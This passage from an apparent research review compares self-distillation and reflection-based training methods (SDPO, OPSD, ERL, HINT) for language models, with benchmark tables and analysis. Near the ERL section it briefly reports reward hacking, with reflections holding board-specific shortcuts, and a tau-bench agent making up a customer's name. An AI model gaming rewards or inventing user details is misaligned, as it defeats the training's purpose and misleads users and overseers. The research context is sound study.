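| Biology | 59.9 | 56.8 | 55.8 | 52.8 |
| Materials science | 77.1 | 78.4 | 75.0 | 79.1 |
| Tool use | 67.7 | 68.5 | 65.0 | 62.1 |

Almost all of SDPO's overall advantage over GRPO comes from chemistry. Without chemistry, SDPO averages 67.4% and GRPO 67.1%. The large chemistry gap for Olmo3-7B is partly due to using the same settings for every task. With the best settings for each task, GRPO's chemistry score rose from 56.7% to 67.7%, which is still far behind SDPO's.

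SDPO's answers were about a third as long as GRPO's on average. In one chemistry example, GRPO's answer was 5,549 tokens long, contained the word "Wait" 25 times, and was wrong, while SDPO's answer was correct and used 764 tokens. Hübotter and colleagues regard the shorter answers as a sign of more efficient reasoning. That seems fair for these questions, although the same tendency was harmful in mathematics.

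### Learning before the first success

Unlike GRPO, SDPO can start learning before the model's first success, because an error message arrives after every attempt. Hübotter and colleagues tested this on nine very hard programming problems. For each problem, the original model had less than a 3% chance of finding a solution in 64 independent attempts. SDPO worked on one problem at a time and updated the weights after every 16 attempts. The researchers compared it with repeated sampling from the unchanged model and with a long conversation that kept past feedback in the prompt.

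Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution in 53.2% of runs, repeated sampling in 41.5% and the conversation in 35.6%. To reach a 22% chance of success, SDPO needed about a third as many attempts as the others. That is the paper's threefold speed-up, and it applies only at that point on the curve. Averaged over the nine problems, the number of attempts before a first success fell by a factor of just 1.2, and SDPO was slower than repeated sampling on four of them. (The average cuts off every run at 2,750 attempts, so it understates the benefit where sampling never succeeded.)

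The baseline is also uncertain. The researchers estimated it from 2,944 samples per problem, and 41.5% is exactly what they would get if four of the nine problems had one success each and the other five had none. A couple more or fewer successes would change the comparison considerably.

Still, SDPO solved one problem that neither alternative solved, in one run after 321 attempts. On most of the hard problems, the self-teacher could not produce a single correct solution at the start, even after reading the feedback. Its judgements about individual tokens still led the model to a correct solution over many updates. This matters for the argument from information per episode because the model learned from a series of failures, each of which carried almost no information in its score.

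### OPSD: learning from a reference solution

Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) developed a similar method, On-Policy Self-Distillation (OPSD), at the same time in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*. It suits problems that come with worked solutions more than tasks like programming, where a compiler can give feedback on an attempt. The self-teacher reads a worked solution from the training data, along with an instruction to understand it and then solve the problem in its own way. As in SDPO, the self-teacher only re-scores the student's attempt, without writing anything itself.

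| | SDPO, programming | OPSD, mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| What the self-teacher reads | Feedback on the attempt and one of the model's own successes | A reference solution |
| Self-teacher's weights | Follow the student slowly | Frozen at the start |
| Attempts per problem in a round | 8 | 1 |
| Longest attempt | 8,192 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| Does training check the attempt? | Yes | No |

Since OPSD never checks the attempt, the student doesn't have to finish it. The first 1,024 tokens are enough to learn from, whereas GRPO in the same study generated eight attempts of up to 16,000 tokens each. Extending OPSD's attempts to 4,096 tokens brought no consistent improvement. Zhao and colleagues think early tokens matter more because they include the choice of approach, and later tokens become easy to predict from the ones before.

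OPSD also reverses the order of the two distributions in the loss, from KL(student ‖ teacher) to KL(teacher ‖ student). This weights each disagreement by the teacher's probability instead of the student's. In the programming example, the closing bracket would dominate the loss, contributing 0.7 × ln 7 ≈ 1.36, because its probability is 0.7 under the self-teacher and only 0.1 under the student. For the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, OPSD's order raised the AIME 2025 score from 36.7% to 41.1% after 100 steps, while the other order lowered it to 35.0%.

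The tests were three mathematics competitions that were not in the training data. At each method's best checkpoint, OPSD beat GRPO by 5.7 points on the 1.7-billion-parameter model, but by less than a point on the models with 4 and 8 billion. Choosing the best checkpoint by its test score inflates both methods' results. After a fixed 100 steps, OPSD was slightly behind GRPO's best results on the two larger models. OPSD therefore roughly matched GRPO on those two models while using far less generated text, and clearly beat it only on the smallest.

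That is the opposite of SDPO's pattern, in which larger models gained most. The reference solutions may explain the difference, since a stronger model wrote them and they probably contained more that was new to a small model than to a large one. SDPO's self-teacher has to work out the lesson from an error message or from the model's own successful attempts, which a weak model does badly. OPSD has a similar limit. Zhao and colleagues note that if a problem is beyond the model's comprehension, the model will not be a useful teacher even when it has the solution.

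Training directly on the reference solutions lowered every model's average score by 1.3 to 2.6 points. The same solutions helped over 100 steps when the self-teacher used them to grade the student's attempts, but performance could collapse with longer training.

### Dense credit can be wrong credit

GRPO's credit is crude, but averaged over enough attempts it points towards a higher pass rate. SDPO's credit points towards whatever the model would predict after reading the feedback, which Hübotter and colleagues acknowledge makes it "inherently biased". If the self-teacher consistently misinterprets an error message in the same way, more attempts will only reinforce the mistake. Hübotter and colleagues also tried mixing the two kinds of credit, with 90% of the weight on GRPO's. The mixture clearly beat SDPO on the weakest model, whose self-teacher was least reliable, but did slightly worse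 on stronger models.

Even a self-teacher that has the correct solution can assign the wrong credit. Suppose the reference solution proves a result by induction, and the student has started a valid proof by contradiction. The self-teacher may give low probabilities to the student's next steps only because they differ from the solution it was given. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026), an audit of OPSD, cites studies that found that targets drifted towards the supplied solution in this way. It also cites evidence that the probability an informed teacher gives to an answer does not necessarily reflect whether the answer is correct.

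Much of the credit also concerns wording. Zhao and colleagues measured the disagreement between student and self-teacher on ten problems. In their training set-up, the disagreement for the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 0.79 on style words such as "okay", "so" and "wait", and 0.06 on mathematical words such as "factor" and "equation". Part of this gap arose because the self-teacher had its long reasoning mode on and the student didn't, but the gap was nearly as large when both had it off. Training would mostly have taught the student to sound like the self-teacher, so the researchers capped how much any one candidate token could contribute to the loss. The cap prevented an early collapse on the smallest model.

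A model's style can affect its reasoning, however. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model 100 mathematics problems that it could sometimes solve. Without help, it averaged about 13,000 tokens per answer, including 183 words of doubt such as "wait", "maybe" and "check". When it could read a full solution, it averaged about 1,900 tokens and 9 words of doubt, and its accuracy rose from 30% to 98%. A model that has read the answer has no reason to hesitate, but a student that learns to imitate its confidence without seeing the answer may stop checking its work.

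To test whether this does harm, Kim and colleagues trained copies of the model on 800 correct answers each. Training on answers written without help lowered its AIME 2024 score only slightly, from 54.8% to 51.0%, while training on answers written with the solution in view cut it to 20.2%. Correctness can't explain the difference, since all the answers were correct. But the answers written with help were also one-sixth as long, so this test alone does not show whether the loss of doubt or the shorter length caused the drop.

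*Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of expressed doubt. It trained four models on their own reasoning with expressions of uncertainty suppressed, and all four got worse on AIME 2024. The reasoning model fell from 50% to 30%, while the other three dropped by only two to four of the test's 30 questions.

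SDPO itself can cause this damage. When Kim and colleagues used it on mathematics with full solutions, the 7-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024 fell by about 40%, while GRPO raised it slightly. They suggest that shorter, more confident answers work well when the training tasks resemble the test, as in chemistry, but badly when the test contains unfamiliar problems that require the model to detect its own mistakes.

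A student can also learn only so much from a teacher whose advantage is knowing the answer to one particular problem. Suppose the student can't tell two problems apart, but one can be solved by induction and the other by contradiction. A self-teacher with the solutions gives 90% probability to "induction" in one case and 90% to "contradiction" in the other. The closest the student can get to both is 50% for each, which doesn't help it choose. *dOPSD* (2026) describes the general result, from an analysis by Zhu and colleagues, as a weak consensus of the informed teachers. "Don't include n" has the same weakness if it expresses one user's wish on one occasion. It is worth training into the weights only if other users who phrase the request the same way tend to want the same thing.

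Giving the self-teacher more information is therefore not always better. Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues, in *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, say it remains unclear when per-token credit helps, when it harms, and which context to give a self-teacher. Kim and colleagues found that SDPO did less damage when they gave the self-teacher only the final write-up of a solution, without the long reasoning that led to it. With this shorter text, the model expressed nearly as much doubt as it did with no help, but its scores on the competition problems still ended below where they started.

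## Whether the gains from self-distillation carry over to new problems

SDPO's score of 48.8% on LiveCodeBench came from 131 problems the model had practised, so it doesn't show whether the model had become a better programmer. To find out, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues split the problems in half and kept one half for testing (*Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, 2026). They otherwise used the original settings and trained three models with each method for 200 steps, repeating every run with four random seeds.

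### Separate problems for training and testing

| Model | GRPO, training problems at step 80, % | SDPO, training problems at step 80, % | GRPO, change on held-out problems by step 200, points | SDPO, change on held-out problems by step 200, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 43.8 | 48.6 | +3.7 | −2.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 45.4 | 49.2 | +4.9 | −0.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 39.7 | 52.9 | +2.6 | −9.9 |

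After 80 steps, about the length of the original experiment, SDPO was clearly ahead on the training problems. But it improved none of the three models on the held-out problems, while GRPO improved all of them. Each half has only about 65 problems, so one problem is worth 1.5 points and a change of −0.5 is too small to interpret. The gap between the methods on the held-out problems is more convincing, because GRPO finished at least 5 points ahead on every model.

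When Adhinarta and colleagues tested the model's programs for the training problems on test cases they had kept out of training, SDPO retained 76% to 91% of its gain, so it had not merely fitted the test cases. The model had learned to write working programs for those problems. That is why the original evaluation, with half its test cases hidden, looked so good, even though the model had not become better at writing programs for other problems.

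Even on the training problems, SDPO lost its lead on the two Qwen3 models. GRPO overtook it after about 160 steps and finished ahead, 50.9% to 48.9% on the smaller model and 54.1% to 51.9% on the larger. On Olmo, SDPO stayed ahead. A training set of 65 problems is easy to memorise, and SDPO might have done better with a larger one, but GRPO was trained on the same 65 problems.

The pattern was similar for science questions and tool use. Here Adhinarta and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on one domain at a time and tested it on all five:

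| Trained on | Accuracy before, % | After SDPO, % | After GRPO, % | SDPO, change in the other four | GRPO, change in the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 30.5 | 52.5 | 51.0 | −12.8 | +1.2 |
| Chemistry | 41.3 | 77.7 | 68.9 | −16.6 | +1.6 |
| Materials science | 59.0 | 73.5 | 76.2 | −7.1 | +1.2 |
| Physics | 59.2 | 73.1 | 72.4 | −12.5 | +0.9 |
| Tool use | 57.9 | 53.5 | 66.3 | +0.9 | −2.1 |

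All the test questions were new, so SDPO's gains carried over to unseen questions of the same kind. It learned faster in biology, chemistry and physics, but by step 200 it was clearly ahead only in chemistry. Performance on other tasks fell sharply. After training on biology, the model scored 32.6% on materials science, where guessing among the four options would give 25%. After training on physics, its tool-use score fell from 57.9% to 12.5%, though results varied greatly between seeds. In some of those runs, the model may have stopped following the required output format without losing the underlying ability.

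Other results are more favorable to SDPO. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used SDPO with a frozen self-teacher to train a model on programming problems. Its LiveCodeBench score rose from 46.7% to 60.1%, compared with 46.8% after GRPO. Some of the training problems may also have been in the test, but SDPO training on tool use alone raised the LiveCodeBench score to 58.5% and the AIME score from 32.7% to 47.7%. Practice with software tools can't have taught the model that much competition mathematics, so SDPO more likely brought out abilities the model already had. In this experiment, GRPO barely improved the model even on the programming tasks it was trained on, so the comparison may also reflect an early stage of training, when SDPO performs best.

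Wang and colleagues also found that SDPO lowered scores on GPQA, the graduate-level science test, whichever domain they trained on. They suggest that training does the most harm to tasks that are close enough to the training domain for the update to affect them but too different to benefit.

The claim that SDPO learns faster at first therefore holds up, at least for tasks like those in training, but SDPO does not consistently teach a skill that transfers to other tasks. Performance on those tasks sometimes rises a lot and sometimes collapses, and nobody has a reliable way to predict which will happen.

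### When imitating the self-teacher would raise the reward

The policy gradient is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the expected reward fastest. A small enough step in another direction also raises the expected reward if its cosine similarity with the policy gradient is positive, and lowers it if the similarity is negative. Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions are the same, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite.

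Imitating a teacher follows the policy gradient exactly if the teacher has a particular form. For one problem, let π(y) be the model's probability of writing the complete answer y, and let R(y) be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The optimal teacher is

π*(y) = π(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where β is a positive number that controls the size of the change, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adhinarta and colleagues prove the agreement in a few lines. With the teacher held fixed, the gradient of the distillation loss is

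∇KL(π ‖ π*) = E[(log Z − R/β) ∇log π] = −(1/β) ∇E[R]

The log Z term drops out because it is the same for every answer and ∇log π averages to zero. Reducing the loss therefore raises the expected reward.

The optimal teacher multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose a model proves a theorem by induction 30% of the time, by contradiction 10% of the time, and fails otherwise. With a factor of 4, the optimal teacher gives about 55% to induction, 18% to contradiction and 27% to failure. Induction is still three times as likely as contradiction, a ratio that a self-teacher is unlikely to preserve if it was given only the induction proof.

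Adhinarta and colleagues tested how far real self-teachers depart from this ideal by comparing each method's first update with the GRPO gradient on held-out problems. On LiveCodeBench with Qwen3-8B, GRPO's training update had a similarity of +0.12 and SDPO's had −0.17. For OPSD, the related method in which the self-teacher reads a worked solution, all 24 variants across four Qwen3 models had negative similarity on mathematics, between −0.21 and −0.07. The self-distillation updates hardly varied from seed to seed, whereas GRPO's were very noisy, so self-distillation did give a steadier signal, but on these models it mostly opposed the held-out gradient.

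However, this test poorly predicts the results of a full training run. Olmo's SDPO update had a slightly positive similarity (+0.06), yet Olmo lost 9.9 points on held-out problems. Some OPSD variants had negative similarity but raised accuracy by 25 points or more. The test covers only the first small step and uses GRPO's gradient as the standard, which probably gives GRPO some advantage.

Armandpour and colleagues made a similar comparison one token at a time. They had a small model continue an answer many times from the same point to see which next tokens tended to lead to success. Distillation pointed towards those tokens more consistently in failed attempts than in successful ones. For Qwen3-1.7B on yes-or-no reading questions, the average similarity was 0.058 in failed attempts and 0.001 in successful ones. Both values are small, but they suggest using self-distillation on failures and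 only the outcome reward on successes. This would also suit cases where GRPO learns nothing because every attempt in a group failed.

### Fewer ways of solving a problem

The example of two proofs of one theorem also shows how self-distillation can narrow the range of solutions a model produces. SDPO gives the self-teacher one of the model's own successful solutions, usually one of the most common kind. The self-teacher then favours similar solutions, which makes them even more common in the next round.

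*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) reproduces this loop in a toy problem with 100 possible actions, where two separate groups of 25 earn the reward. The starting model slightly favoured one rewarded group. GRPO kept choosing actions from both groups as long as it was penalised for drifting from the starting model. Self-distillation collapsed onto the favoured group however strong the penalty was.

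The same thing seems to happen in language models. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review of self-distillation, cites an experiment in which Qwen3-8B's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 71.9% to 73.4%, while the share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 83.6% to 78.5%. Adhinarta and colleagues likewise found that Qwen3-14B wrote fewer structurally different programs per training problem after SDPO than after GRPO. Someone who wants one answer may not mind the loss of variety, but it matters more for further training, because on a hard problem the rare solution may be the only success that an outcome reward can reinforce.

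*DemoPSD* (2026) adjusts how closely the student follows the self-teacher according to how much they disagree. On graduate-level science questions unlike those in training, it scored 7.9 points higher than SDPO on average. It also kept the model's token probabilities more spread out, with an entropy of 0.56 after chemistry training versus 0.32 for SDPO. But entropy can stay high when a model only varies its wording, and *One Symptom, Three Levers* argues that only repeated attempts show whether it can still find different solutions. The higher score on new questions is therefore stronger evidence than the entropy that DemoPSD's adjustment works.

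### Learning a way of reasoning instead of the solution

Qwen3 models can be set either to reason at length before answering or to answer more directly. In OPSD's main experiments, the self-teacher had long reasoning turned on and the student had it turned off. So besides being able to read the solution, the self-teacher had the advantage of predicting text in the style of a model that reasons at length.

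Adhinarta and colleagues varied the two separately. These are Qwen3-8B's average scores on three mathematics competitions with long reasoning off, where the untrained model scored 19.3%:

| What the self-teacher reads | Self-teacher's long reasoning on, % | Self-teacher's long reasoning off, % |
|---|---|---|
| The correct solution | 33.1 | 19.5 |
| A solution to a different problem | 33.2 | 19.1 |
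| No solution | 44.6 | 20.4 |

Giving the self-teacher the correct solution worked no better than giving it an irrelevant one, and leaving the solution out worked best. The results depended instead on whether the self-teacher's long reasoning was switched on. When it was, the students wrote answers about three to six times as long, and many inserted an extra marker that closes a block of reasoning, as if their own long reasoning were on. A user could get more by turning on long reasoning in the untrained model, which then scored 63.1%. With long reasoning on in testing, all six trained versions scored between 64.5% and 65.3%, so the solution made no visible difference there either.

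Two Meta researchers, Qiu and Agarwal, independently found the same pattern in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* and call it "reasoning arbitrage". Withholding the solution from the self-teacher improved the student's score by 15 points with the 4-billion-parameter model and 9 points with the 8-billion-parameter model. Seeing the solution did raise the self-teacher's own accuracy, from under 3% to between 41% and 64% on problems that the models had failed in 12 attempts. But it did not make the self-teacher's token probabilities a good guide for a student without the solution.

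The switch can't explain everything. Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, turned long reasoning off for both student and self-teacher on Qwen3-8B. Training with the correct solutions raised the AIME 2024 score from 28.5% to 45.0%, and training with solutions to other mathematics problems raised it to 55.8%. Training with physics solutions lowered accuracy and left many answers repeating endlessly. Shrestha and Tessier (2026), in *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, also had long reasoning off for both. The average score on four mathematics tests rose from 35.6% to 59.5% with the correct solutions and to 67.6% with mismatched ones.

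These gains conflict with the right-hand column of the table, where the student learned almost nothing from a self-teacher with the switch off. This may be partly because Shrestha and Tessier trained for longer and on longer attempts. Even a worked solution to a different problem seems able to get the self-teacher to reason in a useful style, which the student then learns.

The student can just as easily pick up a worse style. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) used a self-teacher with long reasoning turned off to train students with it turned on. The students' answers became 26% shorter, and average accuracy across three Qwen3 models fell from 53.5% to 36.6%. When both had long reasoning turned on, removing the difference in style, accuracy still fell to 50.7%. They also found that performance in both mathematics and programming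 generally declined as they extended training towards 300 steps.

The loss of doubt that Kim and colleagues described is another case of this. In their experiments on Qwen3-8B, the harm was easy to miss because it didn't show up in training scores. When long reasoning was on and the self-teacher's prompt included only the final write-up of each solution, SDPO's training scores were comparable to GRPO's. But on AIME 2024, SDPO kept getting worse during training while GRPO stayed roughly level. With long reasoning off, SDPO's training score rose slightly while its AIME score fell from 25% to 23%.

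The cleanest test of whether expressing doubt helps is still the fine-tuning experiment in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*. After that training, the reasoning model scored lower and corrected its own mistakes less often. This supports the idea that words like "wait" help the model reason, although a model could presumably learn to write them without checking anything.

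Purified OPSD is meant to remove the style and keep the useful content. It discounts whatever the self-teacher would predict from the solution alone and keeps its target close to what the original model predicts from the problem alone. Qiu and Agarwal tested it with long reasoning enabled for both the student and the self-teacher. After 100 steps, Purified OPSD scored 0.7 to 1.9 points above the untrained Qwen3 models on new mathematics problems, while ordinary OPSD scored 1.9 to 3.6 points below them. On LiveCodeBench, its final score was 4.5 points higher than ordinary OPSD's.

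The gains are small, but they are some of the best evidence that giving the self-teacher a solution can help the student on new problems. Without a solution, the self-teacher in this set-up would have been identical to the student and the update would have been zero, so the switch to self-distillation alone can't explain the gains. An irrelevant solution might still have produced part of them.

### Scoring an attempt without looking for the mistake

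In SDPO and OPSD, the self-teacher scores an attempt without writing down where it went wrong. Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* that this is the main problem, because finding a mistake in a long argument requires reasoning.

Some of the experiments used logic puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. In one puzzle, Liam denies the claim "Yara is a knave if and only if she is a knight." Yara must be one or the other, so the claim is false and Liam's denial is true. The model correctly evaluated the claim as false but left out the denial, and so concluded that Liam was lying. A reader could find this mistake using a reference solution that identifies Liam as a knight, but only by comparing it with the model's attempt line by line.

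Maniparambil and colleagues marked the first mistake in hundreds of failed attempts, then measured whether the self-teacher's predictions changed more just after the mistake than after sound sentences in the same attempt. The scores below are in standard deviations, for Qwen3-1.7B judging its own work, and a score of 0 means that nothing unusual happened at the mistake:

| What the self-teacher reads | Logic puzzles | Mathematics | Harder mathematics |
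|---|---|---|---|
| The reference solution | −0.17 | +0.14 | +0.07 |
| A critique by the same model | +0.16 | +0.25 | +0.18 |
| A critique by GPT-5.2 | +0.75 | +0.99 | +0.78 |

Given the reference solution, the self-teacher barely reacted at the mistake. Both critics had read that same solution, so their critiques added no facts about the correct answer. Instead, the critics searched for the mistake, and the self-teacher could then apply what they found to particular tokens. GPT-5.2 was also more skilled at this search, so the middle row is the fairer comparison with the first. On the logic puzzles, GPT-5.2's critiques also made the self-teacher much more likely to predict a word such as "wait" or "but" after a mistake than after a sound sentence (24% of the tokens checked, compared with 8%). The reference solution did not have this effect, so a critique might restore some of the doubt that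 a full solution removes.

Small models are poor critics, however. Qwen3-1.7B quoted a passage within five sentences of a real mistake in only about 20% of failed attempts, compared with 57% to 67% for GPT-5.2. In the puzzle about Liam, its critique endorsed the faulty reasoning. Qiu and Agarwal found a similar weakness in models up to 8 billion parameters. When they showed a self-teacher the solution and an attempt that had already gone wrong, it continued the attempt to a correct answer in 75% to 89% of cases. But when they asked whether the attempt was correct so far, it detected the mistake in only 13% to 26% of cases. It seems to have solved the problem again from the solution without identifying the student's mistake.

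Maniparambil and colleagues then trained with the critiques. They used 320 puzzles with four to eight inhabitants and tested on larger puzzles with nine to eleven, which the model had never practised:

| Training method | Larger puzzles solved, % |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 50.9 |
| GRPO with critiques by GPT-5 mini | 56.4 |
| GRPO with a self-teacher that reads the reference solution | 56.7 |
| The same, with the model's own critiques added | 59.3 |
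| The same, with critiques by GPT-5 mini instead | 60.6 |

The third row shows that self-distillation can help on harder problems when an outcome reward still determines which attempts count as good. Critiques improved on both starting points, and the model's own critiques gave most of the benefit while adding only about 6% to the time per step. Maniparambil and colleagues also ran a much smaller pilot on four puzzles that a model had failed in all 64 attempts. GRPO solved one of them by chance, and training with critiques solved two of the other three.

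This is promising, but it covers 100 training steps on one kind of puzzle, where every critic could consult a verified solution. A correct diagnosis may not be enough in other settings. Qiu and Agarwal trained models on verified corrections, each of which continued a flawed attempt to the right answer. The models got better at predicting such corrections, but when they continued from a mistake on a new problem, they did worse than models trained with ordinary OPSD. Replacing all the usual training with corrections lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's competition scores by 7 points. The recovery test had only 20 to 25 problems, and the models already solved about 90% of them before this training, so there was little room to improve.

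## Reflection and text feedback in training for multi-step tasks

The critiques in the logic puzzles helped because they marked the sentence where an argument went wrong. Finding the mistake is harder when the model is an agent, which acts, reads the response and acts again, perhaps dozens of times. Each turn is one message or tool call by the model, with any reasoning that comes before it. A wrong choice in the third turn may cause no visible trouble until the tenth. GRPO gives every turn in the episode the same credit.

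Researchers have tried to improve on this by adding language to the reward. In some methods, the model reads feedback, tries again and learns from the better attempt. Other methods use the feedback to decide which turns of the original attempt deserve credit or blame.

### Attempt, reflect, retry

Experiential Reinforcement Learning (ERL) moves Reflexion's loop into training, so that the weights change as well as the prompt. In *Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026), one round works like this:

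1. **Attempt.** The model tries a task and receives a reward and some text from the environment.
2. **Reflect.** If the attempt earned less than the full reward, the model reads the record and writes down what to do differently. It can also consult a stored reflection that worked earlier in training.
3. **Retry.** The model tries the same task again with the new reflection in its prompt.
4. **Reward.** GRPO updates the model on both attempts and on the reflection, which earns whatever reward the second attempt earned.
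5. **Absorb.** If the second attempt earned a reward, the model also trains to produce it from the task alone, without the reflection.

Step 5 matters because nobody will supply a reflection when the finished model meets a new task.

Shi and colleagues tested ERL on two grid puzzles and on HotpotQA with a search tool. In Frozen Lake, the agent has to cross a grid without falling into a hole, and in Sokoban it has to push a box onto a target. The researchers withheld the rules and marked the squares with arbitrary letters, so the model had to find out by trial what each letter meant. GRPO made 10 attempts per task. ERL made about half as many first attempts, which left computing for the reflections and retries. These are the scores on new tasks, where 1 is perfect:

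| Model and task | GRPO | ERL | ERL without written reflections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, Frozen Lake | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-4B, Sokoban | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Olmo-3-7B, Frozen Lake | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Olmo-3-7B, HotpotQA | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Olmo-3-7B, Sokoban | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.06 |

In the last column, the model retried without a written reflection, seeing the raw record of its first attempt and a general request to improve. For Qwen3-4B on Sokoban, retrying this way accounts for 0.53 of the 0.81 gain, and the written reflection accounts for the rest. GRPO probably made no progress on Sokoban because it almost never had a success to learn from, and a successful retry supplies one. On Frozen Lake, however, retrying without a reflection left Qwen3-4B well below GRPO.

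These puzzles suit reflection unusually well. The rules are the same on every board, so one correct sentence about what a letter means helps with all of them. A model can also work out that meaning quickly, because the environment reports after each move whether the agent moved, fell or hit a wall. Olmo's low Sokoban score suggests that a model still has to be capable of inferring the rule from this feedback.

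An early version of ERL also reflected on successful attempts, which encouraged reward hacking, where a model earns reward without learning the intended skill. Some reflections contained shortcuts that guaranteed success on the current board but were useless on any other. Shi and colleagues therefore restricted reflection to attempts that fell short. Removing stored reflections raised Olmo's Sokoban score slightly, from 0.20 to 0.24, perhaps because the store still held mistaken lessons from early in training.

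### Learning from another model's critiques

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, used a similar loop in which a different model writes the feedback. The student, Llama 3.1 8B, answers a question, reads a critique from a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, and revises once. It gets no critique during testing, so training has to improve its first answer.

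Applying GRPO to both answers often fails to do this. The student learns to use a critique well, but its first answers may be no better than those of a student that never saw one.

Song and colleagues developed two remedies. One trains the student to write the revised answer directly from the question. The advantage of each revision is its reward minus the average reward for the *first* answers. If all eight first answers are wrong and all eight revisions are right, GRPO would subtract the average of the revisions and get 1 − 1 = 0, so the student would learn nothing even though the critiques had fixed every answer. Subtracting the average of the first answers gives 1 − 0 = 1.

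The student wrote its revision with the critique in view, and in theory training should correct for that by weighting each revision by

π(revision | question) / π(revision | question, critique)

The weight is the product of this ratio over every token. If each of 200 tokens is 5% less likely without the critique, the weight is about 1/29,000. Such weights made training unstable, so Song and colleagues dropped them and accepted some bias.

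Their other remedy keeps the usual reward and also trains the student to predict the critique of its own answer. Every token of the critique is then a training target, even if all the answers were wrong. This doesn't explicitly teach the student to write a better answer, but the student uses the same weights to predict critiques and to solve problems.

| Task | Before, % | GRPO, first answer only, % | GRPO, both answers, % | Training on revisions, % | Predicting critiques, % |
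|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and knaves | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Binary matrix puzzles | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| Shortest paths | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH500 | 37.6 | 55.8 | 57.8 | 59.8 | 63.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 2.5 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 5.8 |

The mathematics rows are for training on the DeepMath problem set. The puzzle gains are very large, except on the matrix puzzles, where GRPO on both answers did almost as well. The mathematics gains are modest, and on AIME they are negligible. A critique can explain a constraint that applies every time a puzzle is played, but it can't quickly make an 8-billion-parameter model good at competition mathematics. Both methods also beat GRPO in creative writing, as judged by a model.

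When Song and colleagues replaced the critiques with only a statement that the answer was correct or incorrect, training on revisions did worse on both tasks they checked, MATH500 and knights-and-knaves puzzles. But the critic was about 30 times the student's size, so some of the critiques' benefit may come from learning from a stronger model, as in ordinary distillation.

### Do numbers and text add up?

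A model's review of its own attempts can also provide a numerical reward. In *RetroAgent* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a 7-billion-parameter model practiced in WebShop, a simulated shopping site where it must buy a product that fits a request. After each attempt, the model estimated what fraction of the task it had completed and wrote a lesson for later. The estimate became a bonus reward if it exceeded the best average success rate so far on that task, so the model could still earn some reward when it found the right item but failed to buy it. The lessons were stored, and the model could read relevant ones during half the attempts in each group.

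| Training on WebShop | Success, % |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.9 |
| GRPO with a different way of adding up rewards over steps | 74.7 |
| The same, with the bonus reward | 79.7 |
| The same, with written lessons | 78.6 |
| Both the bonus and the lessons | 78.9 |
| Both, with extra training in judging attempts | 82.3 |

More than half of each apparent gain over GRPO comes from the change in the second row, which does not involve reflection. The bonus and the lessons each add another 4 or 5 points, and using both adds no more than using either alone. The differences between 78.6, 78.9 and 79.7 are well within the variation between runs. It is plausible that the gains overlap, since the bonus and the lessons come from the same model's review of the same attempt.

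Improving the model's judgement of its own attempts seems to help more than adding a second form of feedback. In the last row, the model also earned a reward for correctly predicting whether its attempt had succeeded. Without this training, its reviews became less accurate as it got better at shopping.

### HINT: a diagnosis for every turn

In ERL, the reflection helps the model make a second attempt. HINT uses it to assign credit within the first one. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight*, combined reflection with self-distillation in these steps:

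1. **Attempt.** The agent tries the task once.
2. **Review.** The same model reads the finished episode and its outcome. For each turn, it writes a short diagnosis and, where it can, a better action.
3. **Inform the self-teacher.** For each turn with a usable diagnosis, a slowly changing copy of the model reads what the agent knew at that point, the immediate response, the final outcome and the diagnosis of that turn. It doesn't see any later action.
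4. **Re-score.** The self-teacher re-scores the agent's original tokens, and training then works much as in SDPO.

HINT uses the outcome only as additional information for the review and the self-teacher. Because it never turns the reward into an advantage, it doesn't need a group of attempts with mixed results.

The main test was the retail part of τ-bench, in which the agent handles returns and exchanges for a simulated customer. A program checks the shop's database at the end. In one episode, the agent had to identify the customer. It made up a name instead of asking for hers, and called a tool that finds people by name and postcode. The tool returned only a message that no such user had been found.

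Given only this reply, the self-teacher disagreed with the agent mostly on the made-up name. When the diagnosis was added, it disagreed on calling that tool at all. The same shift appeared across all the turns in which the agent chose the wrong tool. Adding the diagnosis raised the share of disagreement on the tool's name from 2.2% to 37.6% and lowered the share on the tool's inputs from 39.8% to 9.1%. So the diagnosis moved the correction from where the mistake became visible to where the agent made it.

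These are the success rates for Qwen3-4B. The agent trained on the retail tasks and shopping tasks separately, and the airline column tests the retail-trained agent on a domain it had not practised:

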